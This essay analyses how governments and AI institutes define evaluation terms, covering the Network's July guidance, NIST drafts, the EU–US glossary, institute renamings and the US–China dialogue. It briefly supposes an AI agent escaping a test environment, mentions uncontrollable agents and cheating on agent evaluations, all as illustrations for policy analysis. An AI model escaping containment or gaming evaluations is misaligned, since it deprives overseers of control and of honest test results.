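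Members had not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems as well as models. The question about risk models is partly about how to define "evaluation". If an evaluation needs no risk model, then running a public benchmark is an evaluation in the same sense as testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

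The fuller guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document, followed in July. It ends with a list of nearly thirty terms, most of them parts of the testing process, such as "test item", "trial", "rubric" and "inference settings" (choices that affect how a model generates its output). These are useful and mostly uncontroversial. The entry for "refusals" is weaker. It describes them as cases in which a model refuses to answer or complete a task because of safeguards, which is circular and adds a cause that a tester usually can't see in a transcript. The entry also omits the three kinds of refusal that the Canadians had distinguished in Farsi, so it has not yet benefited from joint testing.

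The guidance relies much more on disclosure than on common definitions. The Network asks evaluators to write their own "precise and operational definition" of what they are measuring, say what it leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. A tester who measures "mathematical reasoning" can define the phrase in their own way but has to publish the definition. Evaluators should also record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the scoring method, and whether safeguards were on. If they adjust prompts to improve performance, they should use test items that don't count toward the final score and document each change.

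The Network insists on uniformity only in scoring. Evaluators who compare models should score the outputs by the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but how they obtain the outputs may vary with the purpose of the test. By this rule, the pilot's mismatched answer-parsing on the maths problems was an error, while its different prompts on SQuAD2.0 were a legitimate choice that needed explaining.

The guidance is narrow in scope, though. It covers automated evaluations of models, chiefly of their capabilities, using existing tests. It excludes red-team testing, automated refusal testing, agentic evaluations, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. The Network's second joint exercise was largely about safeguards and refusals, and the third was about agents, so two of its three exercises fall mainly outside the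 guidance. Members say many of the practices carry over to agents, and AISI reports that agents will get particular attention in the next round.

### The two NIST drafts

The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI wrote the draft from its own measurement research and its experience testing models with US companies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three sections, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, which are followed by a glossary. The draft therefore covers analysis, while the Network's guidance stops short of interpreting results. The draft also covers agents.

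The glossary supports the practices, and CAISI treated it as unfinished. It asked readers which other common terms it should define there, or which terms the field should "use in a standardized manner". These are different requests, because CAISI can define a word for its own document but can't make anyone else adopt it. Even the Network's guidance, which follows the NIST draft closely, uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", with a short note that the two correspond.

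CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July the Network was still citing the initial public draft, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since. The closest thing the US and the Network have to a common vocabulary for benchmark tests is still based on a draft that may change.

A second draft covers the wider terms. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The first item on which NIST sought comment was the definitions and uses of these terms, which suggests that the draft defines them but that NIST does not consider the definitions settled. The draft also introduces its own vocabulary, in which an assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools"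 that produce data on "Blocks". Comments closed on 6 October 2026, so these definitions are provisional too.

### Whether a test can do without agreed words

Every one of these tests does seem to have begun with a definition, as someone who puts definitions first will object. Nobody could mark a Cantonese response until Singapore had written down what "acceptable" meant, and the July guidance has evaluators define what they measure before they run anything. But the institutes started with a rough definition, found the cases that broke it and revised the rule or the labels, which suggests that the wording can't be finished before testing starts. A committee could work the same way if it marked a few hundred responses between drafts.

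It is harder to answer the complaint that the methods route stopped at much the same place as the EU–US list, which left out the terms that legislators were still disputing. The Network has written guidance for the tests its members disagree about least, and has postponed red-teaming, agents and what a result means. It also hasn't said how much risk is too much. Adan, Guest and Araujo had advised it to leave that question alone, arguing that the answer depends more on values than on evidence. That may be sensible advice for a network of technical institutes, but a government needs an answer to decide whether a foreign test result should keep a product off its market.

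Those who favor agreeing on test methods first can reply that a common word matters less when everyone states their settings. In the SQuAD2.0 table, for example, readers can see why 73.3 and 82.7 differ and choose the figure that suits their purpose, without agreeing on what "performance" means. This reply is nearly decisive for tests with a right answer.

The case for agreeing on test methods first is weaker for harm, where the score depends on how the tester judges a warning or a referral to a doctor. Other governments could see those judgements only if the tester published the marked responses, which isn't always possible. Canada's institute, as AISI summarises its position, favours maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive material, including datasets on cyber, chemical and biological dangers and details of successful jailbreaks. In those fields, a foreign government may have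 to take the report's wording largely on trust. Testing whole products raises a further problem, even when nothing is secret. The Singapore AI Safety Institute observes that there is no universal pass mark for an AI system and that results from different deployments are difficult to compare, and it calls for shared reporting standards. Those standards would require agreement on the headings to report under.

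## The case that shared vocabularies cover up disagreement

Sceptics doubt that governments settle anything when they agree on a word. They argue that officials can sign the same sentence because each government still interprets it differently, and that people then mistake the signing for progress. If they are right, it does not matter whether definitions or test methods come first.

Suppose Country A and Country B agree that developers must reduce the risks of advanced models to an "acceptable level". Country A means that a model must give a would-be hacker no more help than a search engine does. Country B means that the model's benefits must outweigh its harms. Country A would block some models that Country B would allow, yet ministers from both countries can honestly sign the agreement. The harm comes when people assume the countries have settled the question and stop working on it.

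Critics of the TTC come close to this argument. *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) called the TTC important for coordination but said its non-binding nature limits its impact. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risky technologies, welcomed the 2022 roadmap but said its objectives "lack concreteness", according to Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road*. CEPA, a think tank, wanted the TTC to align the US and EU on tough issues and "not shy away from disagreement". Lee-Makiyama and Baker's *The Tech and Trade Council*, subtitled "An accident report", was harsher, but it was written before the TTC had issued any AI roadmap. All four complaints are about weak or evasive agreements in general, so applying them to glossaries is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

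### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats use the phrase "constructive ambiguity" for wording that both sides can accept because it is unclear. A standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could take it to mean some of them, while Arab governments could take the French text's "des territoires" to mean all of them. The Council passed the resolution unanimously, and the parties have disagreed about its meaning ever since.

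A vague text may be worth having if it helps end a war, but vagueness seems harder to justify in a glossary, because people write glossaries to be clear.

Testing does limit how long a term can stay ambiguous. Governments can leave the meaning of "territories" open for decades, but someone grading a chatbot's answers has to decide whether a partial answer counts as harmful in order to score it. A vague word in a test therefore gets a precise meaning fairly quickly, though perhaps a different one in each country. Words can stay vague much longer in documents that aren't used for testing.

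It is also hard to argue that the EU–US list itself hides the two sides' differences, because the experts printed each side's definition beside the shared one and said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation. The criticism applies better to the publicity. When the second edition came out, Nextgov reported that leaders had "focused on creating uniformity in AI terminology" and had found common ground. Someone who read only that story would have thought the two governments had agreed on more than they had.

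### Boundary objects

Sociologists have a more favorable account of things that different people use in different ways. A 1989 study by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer describes the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where the people involved never had to agree on what the museum was for. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his ideas about evolution and the environment. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing animals, and some of the trappers who supplied specimens mainly wanted to be paid.

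Star and Griesemer used the term *boundary object* for the things that let these people cooperate. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Maps of California were one example. The amateur collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed zones of plant and animal life, but both had the same state outline.

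The idea gives defenders of shared vocabularies a good reply to the sceptics, because a loose term can let people begin joint work when they would otherwise still be arguing about the term. "Advanced AI systems" is a plausible example, though it shows at most that the loose term didn't get in the way. The Network's members used it in 2024 to cover four existing terms without choosing between them, and most of them went on to run two large joint exercises. But three of the members had already started a joint test before the Network published that wording, so they evidently didn't need it to begin.

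Star and Griesemer's explanation relied on standard methods as well as boundary objects. Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they caught it, so a trapper with no interest in evolution could still bring in a specimen that a biologist could use. In its July guidance, the Network similarly leaves definitions to testers but asks them to record how they ran the test. If the comparison holds, loose terms are a reasonable start when people also share a procedure, but the sceptics have a much stronger case when people share only the terms.

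### The legal argument for separate definitions

Lawyers have their own reason to resist common definitions. A definition in a statute determines who has legal duties, which is for a legislature to decide. If a TTC expert group could fix the meaning of "AI system" for both sides, a few officials and advisers would be deciding which companies had to comply with the law. The EU and the US accepted this argument in their roadmap, where they repeated that the joint work "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". Sceptics will call that an escape clause, but lawyers would say trade officials were right to include it.

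A government can change its term for a technology without changing the legal definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that SI, for the purposes of the order, covers what a federal statute already calls AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Agencies have based contract requirements, grant programmes and reporting obligations on that statutory definition, and only Congress can amend it.

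American diplomats, who would have to negotiate any shared vocabulary, got similar instructions. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports on an internal cable that requires the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged.

The order also departs from the definition the US had agreed with the EU. The second edition of the EU–US list defines an AI system by its "explicit or implicit" objectives, which is broader than "human-defined" ones. Two years later, the White House took the narrower definition from federal law. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that the shared definition meant little to the US government. But the legal view also predicts this choice, because an executive order has to fit American statutes and doesn't have to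 fit a voluntary list.

The meaning of the new term may still change. In *AI by any other name?*, the attorney Dickey writes that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing statutes. She warns that organisations may have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all.

The legal argument is strong for "AI system" and for terms to which a law attaches a threshold, but weak for most others. Most testing terms, such as "rubric" and "trial", impose no duties on anyone, so governments could agree on them without affecting their legislatures' powers. A legislature can also choose to copy a shared definition, as the EU largely did with the OECD's.

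### What changed when the institutes changed their names

The UK institute, the US institute and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names between February and December 2025. If sceptics are right to suspect that official terms are only loosely connected to practice, we would expect the institutes to have kept testing much as before.

The UK was the first to change its institute's name, in February, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* took the change as a sign of the institute's focus on national security. The timing suggested a diplomatic motive as well. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, noted that the change followed a meeting at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised AI safety efforts. Brad Carson, president of MacKenzie's organisation,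 the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name than about whether the work continued, and he argued that safety and security go hand in hand. Five months later the UK institute led the cybersecurity strand of the Network's agent exercise, which fits the new name, though it might well have done the same under the old one.

The US gave a sharper explanation for its name change. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The new name, CAISI, replaced "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation".

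Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming meant. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw "a deeper change in national priorities". Carvao (2025) described a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Carson, quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Reporting from the time gives Carson some support. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities under a name that still contained "Safety". Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025),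 also expected testing and evaluation to continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial systems.

Both sides may be right, because the center's duties include more than testing. Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, work that a "safety" institute could also do. But he also told it to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. Those instructions could easily change how an American delegate negotiates a definition, even if they don't change how anyone runs a test.

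The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page of the same name lists the same six duties as the 2025 statement, almost word for word. "SI" has replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" has replaced the references to a particular NIST laboratory. Lower down, the page still uses the old terms in announcing a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model and a blog post about cheating on "AI agent evaluations".

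Before it was renamed, the center suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and that, according to two former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A foreign institute can easily translate "SI" into "AI", but the missing reports are a bigger problem because it can't compare its own results with results it never sees.

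CAISSI still publishes drafts on method. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means roughly how much a system improves what its users can do. The Network had left such studies out of its July guidance, so the US is now drafting on this subject in its own vocabulary before a common one exists.

The Network's change of name in December 2025 is the hardest to interpret. The UK government said it reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. It didn't mention that "safety" had already disappeared from the names of the British and American members. A name with "measurement" and "evaluation" in it was presumably easier for everyone to accept. The members also describe the Network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,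 said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Two months later, NIST presented American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network is thus close to a boundary object itself, since its members can publish one list of practices without agreeing on why they want it.

Here the work changed at least somewhat, from joint tests of refusals under the old name to guidance on measuring capabilities under the new one. That is consistent with a move away from safety, but the members may simply have begun with the tests that were easiest to standardise.

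### One US–China dialogue with two names

In September 2026 the US and China gave the same talks different names. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's enthusiasm for the term. Two days later its spokesman still called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing had used much the same description in May, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree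 on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments used different words for what looks like the same arrangement. Both described a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for reporting incidents. This is almost the reverse of the constructive ambiguity in Resolution 242, where the parties accepted one phrase and took it to mean different things. Since the two names also refer to the same technology, at least under Trump's order, the disagreement is visible and does little harm.

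Some confusion is still likely, because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers use it for a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out. Trump's order defines super intelligence broadly enough to include a program that recommends films. The members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence are not trying to ban such programs.

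"Incident" is a better example of what worries sceptics, because both governments use the word and, as Berkowitz notes, it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as subjects for later talks. But suppose an agent escapes from a test environment in one country and its developer stops it within an hour. If one government counts that as an incident and the other doesn't, neither can learn much from silence on the line, which could mean that nothing has happened or that the other side didn't think an event was worth reporting.

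Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also described an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that understanding in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders have no text they could use to work out what "take part" requires.

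### Three questions of fact

Those who would start with definitions, those who would start with test methods, and the sceptics disagree partly about facts that anyone can check in the documents and in what governments did with them.

1. **Did governments agree on any term that they had been disputing?** People who would start with definitions need some examples, because agreeing on a word that nobody was arguing about shows little. Sceptics expect the disputed terms to be missing or vague. Those who prefer to start with test methods expect testers to settle such terms while marking results, if anyone settles them at all. A missing term isn't automatically a point for the sceptics, since officials may have had good legal reasons to wait for a legislature. It becomes one if the legislature acts and nobody returns to the term.

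2. **Does one word cover the same things in each place?** Comparing the wording isn't enough to find out, because "SI" and "AI" currently cover the same systems under US federal policy, while two governments can both say "incident" and mean different events. It is better to take a particular model or test and ask whether each official definition covers it.

3. **Did anyone use the definitions?** A law, a technical standard, a contract or a marking guide that took its wording from a shared list would count as use. Praise in a summit statement would not. This question matters most for the boundary-object defence. If two institutes ran a joint test with the help of a term they understood differently, the loose wording was useful. If nobody used the term for anything, its defenders can't say that it helped joint work to begin.

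## What the EU–US list settled and what it left out

The EU–US list is the easiest place to check whether governments agreed on any term they had been disputing. Its first edition shows each side's definition beside the final one, so a reader can compare them entry by entry to see whether either side gave anything up.

### How the experts built the first edition

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts chose terms based on whether they were essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining them would help the EU and the US cooperate. In a risk-based approach, the rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. The experts took definitions from official documents, international standards and academic papers, and adapted them to AI where they thought it necessary.

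Next, the experts sorted the terms. A "foundational" term was one that mattered to the risk-based approach and was already defined by both sides. A "pending" term was one whose definition the experts couldn't yet set or change because lawmakers or another institution on either side was dealing with it. The experts wrote entries for the 65 foundational terms and gave each of the 41 pending terms a line in an annex.

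Quite a few of the EU and US columns are blank:

| Cluster | Terms | No EU text | No US text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| Measurement | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Governance | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Trustworthy | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 22 | 5 |

Of the 65 entries, 27 have text from only one side, although both sides were supposed to have defined every foundational term. In most of these 27, the final definition is that side's text. A blank column doesn't always mean that a side had nothing, since the empty columns for "autonomy" and "input data" still cite a source.

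That leaves 38 entries in which the experts had two texts to compare. In 17, the final wording comes entirely from one column, ten times from the EU's and seven from the US's. In 20, the experts combined the two texts or wrote something new. In the remaining entry, "profiling", both columns quote the EU's data protection regulation, so there was nothing to reconcile.

The ten-to-seven split is weak evidence of fair bargaining because the column headings are misleading. The "EU definition" of a chatbot comes from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, and the "US definition" comes from the Council of Europe. The US column takes its definition of a language model from a 2003 Uppsala University paper on predicting Swedish words. For "reliability" it quotes an OECD glossary of statistics, where the term refers to how far later estimates differ from earlier ones. Presumably no American official was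 proposing that as the meaning of reliability in AI. When the two columns differ, the difference is often between two reference works, and choosing one of them doesn't show that the governments resolved a dispute.

### The testing terms came from one side

The measurement cluster matters most for governments that test AI, and it is the most lopsided. Its EU column has an entry for "accuracy" but is empty for the other five terms: "test", "evaluation", "verification", "validation", and the umbrella term for all four. The experts took those five from the glossary of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US commission that published its final report in 2021.

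The distinction between verification and validation is useful. Suppose a company builds a speech recogniser for hospitals and specifies that it must get 95% of words right. Verification provides evidence that the product meets that specification. Validation provides evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use, such as letting a doctor dictate notes safely. The recogniser could pass verification but fail validation if the 5% of words it gets wrong are mostly drug names. The commission's glossary offered two definitions of "test", and the experts kept the broader one, which also covers tests on materials and organisms. They dropped the one about running a system under specified conditions and recording the results, which is closer to what an AI institute does. They adopted their entry for "evaluation" without any European text to compare it with.

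There is little sign of a dispute here either. The list's separate entry for "model validation", taken from the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, is so close to the American commission's definition of validation that both probably come from an older quality-management standard. The blank column is still a missed opportunity, since the experts gave comparing the two vocabularies as one reason for the exercise.

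The experts defined "validation" but also listed it among the pending terms, which they said they couldn't define. This is probably because the word has a second meaning. In machine learning, developers train a model on one set of examples, adjust its settings using a second set, called validation data, and test it on a third. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined "validation data" together with "training data" and "testing data". The latter two terms are also on the pending list.

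The two meanings can mislead people. A developer who says they "validated" a model may mean only that engineers tuned it on the second set of examples, while a regulator may think somebody confirmed it was fit for a particular use. The second edition made this slightly worse. Its new entry for "loss function" mentions a "validation set" without explaining it and describes training as minimising errors on that set, whereas developers normally minimise errors on the training set and keep the validation examples separate.

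### Where the experts had to choose

"Safety" is the best example of the experts choosing one definition over another. The EU column describes AI safety as reducing the risk of accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective, careless training or other mistakes in building the system. The US column quotes a 2022 ISO/IEC specification, under which AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The experts adopted the ISO/IEC text and left out the EU column's reference to accidents.

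The choice changes what a safety tester would look for. If somebody aims a weapon using an image recogniser that works perfectly, the harm is not an accident, but it does endanger life, so the final definition covers it as long as the defined conditions include misuse. If a training mistake makes a hiring program reject qualified women, the result is unintended and harmful, but it doesn't obviously endanger anyone's life, health or property, so under the final definition it would be a matter of bias rather than safety.

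The EU probably did not give way in any legal sense, but the text in its column comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, mostly American researchers. Three months before the list, *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), from the European consumer federation BEUC, had pointed out that EU legislators had already defined "safety" and "risk" in product safety law and chemicals law. The experts put neither law's definitions in the EU column.

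The experts combined the EU and US definitions of "Trustworthy AI" rather than choosing between them. Under the EU text, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The US text lists characteristics from NIST's risk management framework, such as being valid and reliable, secure and resilient, and fair with harmful bias managed. The final definition gives the three EU components, then the US list, then another sentence from the EU text saying that the people and processes around a system must be trustworthy too.

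This looks like a compromise, but "lawful" has no counterpart in NIST's list. Hiring software sold in both Ohio and Austria could have every characteristic NIST lists but lack some documentation that EU law requires. It would be trustworthy everywhere under the US column, but not in Austria under the EU column. The joint definition seems to follow the EU column, if all three components are compulsory. Whether the software is "trustworthy" would then depend on which country's law applies, which is the difference a shared term was meant to bridge. The second edition adds a sentence on human rights and democratic values to the definition but does not resolve this problem.

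In the final EU–US list, "robustness" covers both technical robustness, a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, and social robustness, which means that the system takes account of the setting it operates in. An institute can measure technical robustness by changing the inputs and counting errors, but it's hard to see what it would count to measure social robustness.

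Joining two texts can also produce a definition with two conflicting meanings. In 2023 the experts defined accuracy as the closeness of estimates to the true values and, informally, as the fraction of predictions that a model gets right. These meanings can rank two models differently. For example, when forecasting ten temperatures, Model A is wrong by 0.1 degrees every time, while Model B is exactly right nine times and wrong by 30 degrees once. Model A's estimates are closer on average, but Model B gets more predictions exactly right.

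| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Fraction exactly right | 0% | 90% |

Model A is more accurate by the first half of the definition, and Model B by the second. The experts removed the fraction in the second edition, so a reader now gets one answer for temperatures. But "closeness" has no obvious meaning when a model has to say whether a picture shows a cat, and people usually report the deleted fraction for such tests.

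### What the experts set aside

The 2022 roadmap named nine terms for which the EU and the US would seek interoperable definitions, so the list can be compared with that commitment. The table presents the terms in the order the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council gave them.

| Term in the roadmap | First edition (2023) | Second edition (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Defined | Amended |
| Risk | Pending | No entry |
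| Harm | Pending | No entry |
| Risk threshold | No entry | No entry |
| Bias | Defined | Amended |
| Robustness | Defined | Unchanged |
| Safety | Defined | Unchanged |
| Interpretability | No entry | No entry |
| Security | Defined | Unchanged |

The list defines a respectable five of the nine terms, but the four missing terms include the ones a regulator needs to act on a test result. A list that leaves "harm" undefined would not help Institutes A and B resolve their disagreement about twelve partial answers. Oddly, the experts defined "harmful bias" while "harm" was still pending. The list also lacked "risk", although the European Commission (2023) described its 65 terms as essential to understanding risk-based approaches to AI when it asked the public for comments.

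The omission of "risk" is unlikely to have been an oversight. A note in the reference list mentions "Definition 5 for 'risk'", taken from NIST's framework, which suggests that someone on the American side had collected at least five definitions of the term.

The pending terms included "artificial intelligence" itself, "generative artificial intelligence", "foundation models", "incident" and "misuse". Most of the 41 were less prominent. Many were names for parties with duties under the AI Act, such as "provider", "importer" and "distributor", or for things that the Act restricts, such as emotion recognition systems. A trade forum that defined "importer" while legislators were still negotiating the Act would have been interfering with the law.

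The consumer group BEUC and its transatlantic partners had warned about this in February 2023. They wanted legislators and courts to define such terms, partly because a narrow transatlantic definition of "bias" might miss kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. In BEUC's press release *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU's artificial intelligence regulation* (2023), director general Monique Goyens said the roadmap "goes too far in trying to define key artificial intelligence concepts". The experts followed the groups' advice for risk and harm but not for safety, bias and discrimination.

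At least two of the pending terms were in open dispute. CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US sent a paper before the council's December 2022 meeting proposing that the EU narrow the AI Act's definition of artificial intelligence. The US wrote that growing cooperation in the council had prompted many of its comments, which makes the consumer groups' worry look reasonable. Europeans also disagreed among themselves about "foundation models". In late November 2023, technology industry associations issued a statement, published as DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), complaining of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the proposals for regulating such models.

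The experts didn't apply their rule very strictly, though. They had said they would leave out terms that legislators were still defining, yet they took the EU text for "input data" from the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which legislators were still debating. They listed "training data", which comes from the same proposal, as pending. Both terms describe data that goes into a system, and neither was especially controversial. The experts gave no reason for treating them differently.

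Neither edition includes "frontier model" or "systemic risk", even among the pending terms. There is an entry for "systemic bias", but it concerns institutions that favour some social groups over others. The omissions mean very little in the first edition, because few official documents used either term for AI in May 2023. Leaving out "systemic risk" is harder to excuse in April 2024, when the experts were quoting from a text of the AI Act that defined it.

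### The second edition

The council took comments from 27 October to 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The experts first removed those that were off the subject, and also those about pending terms. They then found that the rest addressed 41 of the 65 existing terms. They rejected the proposals for 14 of these terms as not meeting their criteria, worked on the other 27, and in the end amended 24, as the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council explains in its account of the method. They also added 13 new terms. (Their overview counts "deep learning" among the 24, but they print no new text for it.)

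Some of the amendments are clear improvements. The first edition divided large language models into "generative or discriminatory" models. The correct technical term is "discriminative", which describes a model that sorts its inputs into classes, and the error was unfortunate in a list that also defines discrimination. The new text avoids both words. The experts also replaced a definition of "model" that fitted only models that assign labels. The new definition also covers models that predict the next word in a sentence or choose a robot's next action.

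They added "prompt", "prompt engineering" and "confabulation" (also known as hallucination), in line with the two governments' decision to give generative AI special emphasis. The entry for "prompt" covers information that a system should respond to as well as descriptions of tasks, so each of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier example is a prompt. This is less clear under ISO/IEC's draft amendment. Oddly, the entries for "prompt" and "confabulation" both use the term "generative AI system", but "generative artificial intelligence" still had no entry.

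Other changes look more doubtful. In the first edition's EU column, discrimination meant treating people in comparable situations less favourably because of a characteristic such as sex, disability or age. The second edition defines it as "differential treatment" based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion, and no longer requires that anyone be treated less favourably. Read literally, this definition would cover a navigation app that offers step-free routes to people in wheelchairs. Consumer groups had feared that the council would define such terms too narrowly, but the experts arguably defined this one too broadly.

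Four of the 13 new terms had been pending in 2023, and the experts marked them with an asterisk:

| New entry | Pending term in 2023 | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Artificial intelligence | OECD |
| Lifecycle of an AI system | Life cycle of an AI system | OECD, "forthcoming" |
| Deep fake | Deepfake | AI Act |
| Training data | Training data | AI Act |

All four definitions came from outside the council. The OECD had revised its definition of an AI system midway through the comment period, and the list cited a still unpublished OECD text for its definition of the lifecycle. The other two definitions came from the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved only in March 2024, as Nextgov noted. The ministers issued their statement on 5 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Initiatives on AI and emerging technologies*.

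Even so, the two sides did agree on "AI system", a term that had been in dispute. The US wanted a narrower definition in 2022, and by 2024 both sides accepted one. The definition in the AI Act as adopted is also narrower than the one in the Commission's draft, which had counted some ordinary statistical methods as AI. It isn't clear how much the American request influenced that change. But the term is one good example of governments settling a contested definition by negotiation, although they negotiated it at the OECD and among European legislators, and the experts on the EU–US list recorded the result. "Deep fake" is weaker evidence, because the US gave up nothing by accepting European wording in a non-binding document.

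The second edition left out the other 37 pending terms. The experts say they reviewed the pending terms to see which to include, but they don't list the ones they left out or explain why. Legislative caution can no longer fully explain the omissions, because the text of the AI Act from which they took "deep fake" also defines "risk", "provider", "importer", "distributor", "testing data" and "testing in real-world conditions", all of them pending a year earlier. They could have copied the Act's definition of risk (the probability of harm combined with its severity) just as easily. They may have held back because the Act was not yet in force, or because American officials were unwilling to endorse a European definition of so central a term while Congress had no general AI law of its own. If American reluctance was the reason, the two sides disagreed about "risk", and the second edition does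 not mention the disagreement.

The second edition also drops the EU and US columns. Each entry now has one definition and one source, so a reader can no longer see what either side started with. The experts printed only the new and amended entries, so anyone looking up "evaluation" has to go back to the first edition.

### Whether silence means consensus

Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an "emerging consensus" on those terms among people who work on AI on both sides of the Atlantic. The inference has some basis, since the people who sent comments were presumably the ones most likely to spot a bad definition, and one of them would probably have objected to an outrageous one.

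But silence is also what one would expect if people had little time and commented on whatever interested them. As a rough check, suppose that each of the 34 contributors picked two terms at random and ignored the rest. The chance that one contributor skips a given term is 1 − 2/65, so

expected number of terms without a comment = 65 × (1 − 2/65)³⁴ ≈ 22.

That is close to the 24 that the experts observed, even though nobody in this model has agreed to anything. Real contributors also tend to focus on the same few controversial terms, which leaves even more of the others untouched.

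The result depends heavily on how many terms each person addressed. If every contributor had picked ten at random,

65 × (1 − 10/65)³⁴ ≈ 0.2,

and 24 terms without comments would need some explanation, though it could still be that people found them dull. The experts published the contributions, so somebody could count the comments and find out which case is nearer the truth. The count alone wouldn't be enough, because a contributor who had read all 65 definitions and liked 60 of them would look the same as one who had read five.

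The notice reposted in AmCham Norway's *Input on the First Edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy* especially requested comments on the "completeness, relevance and correctness" of the definitions. This was a request for corrections, so people who agreed with a definition had no particular reason to write in.

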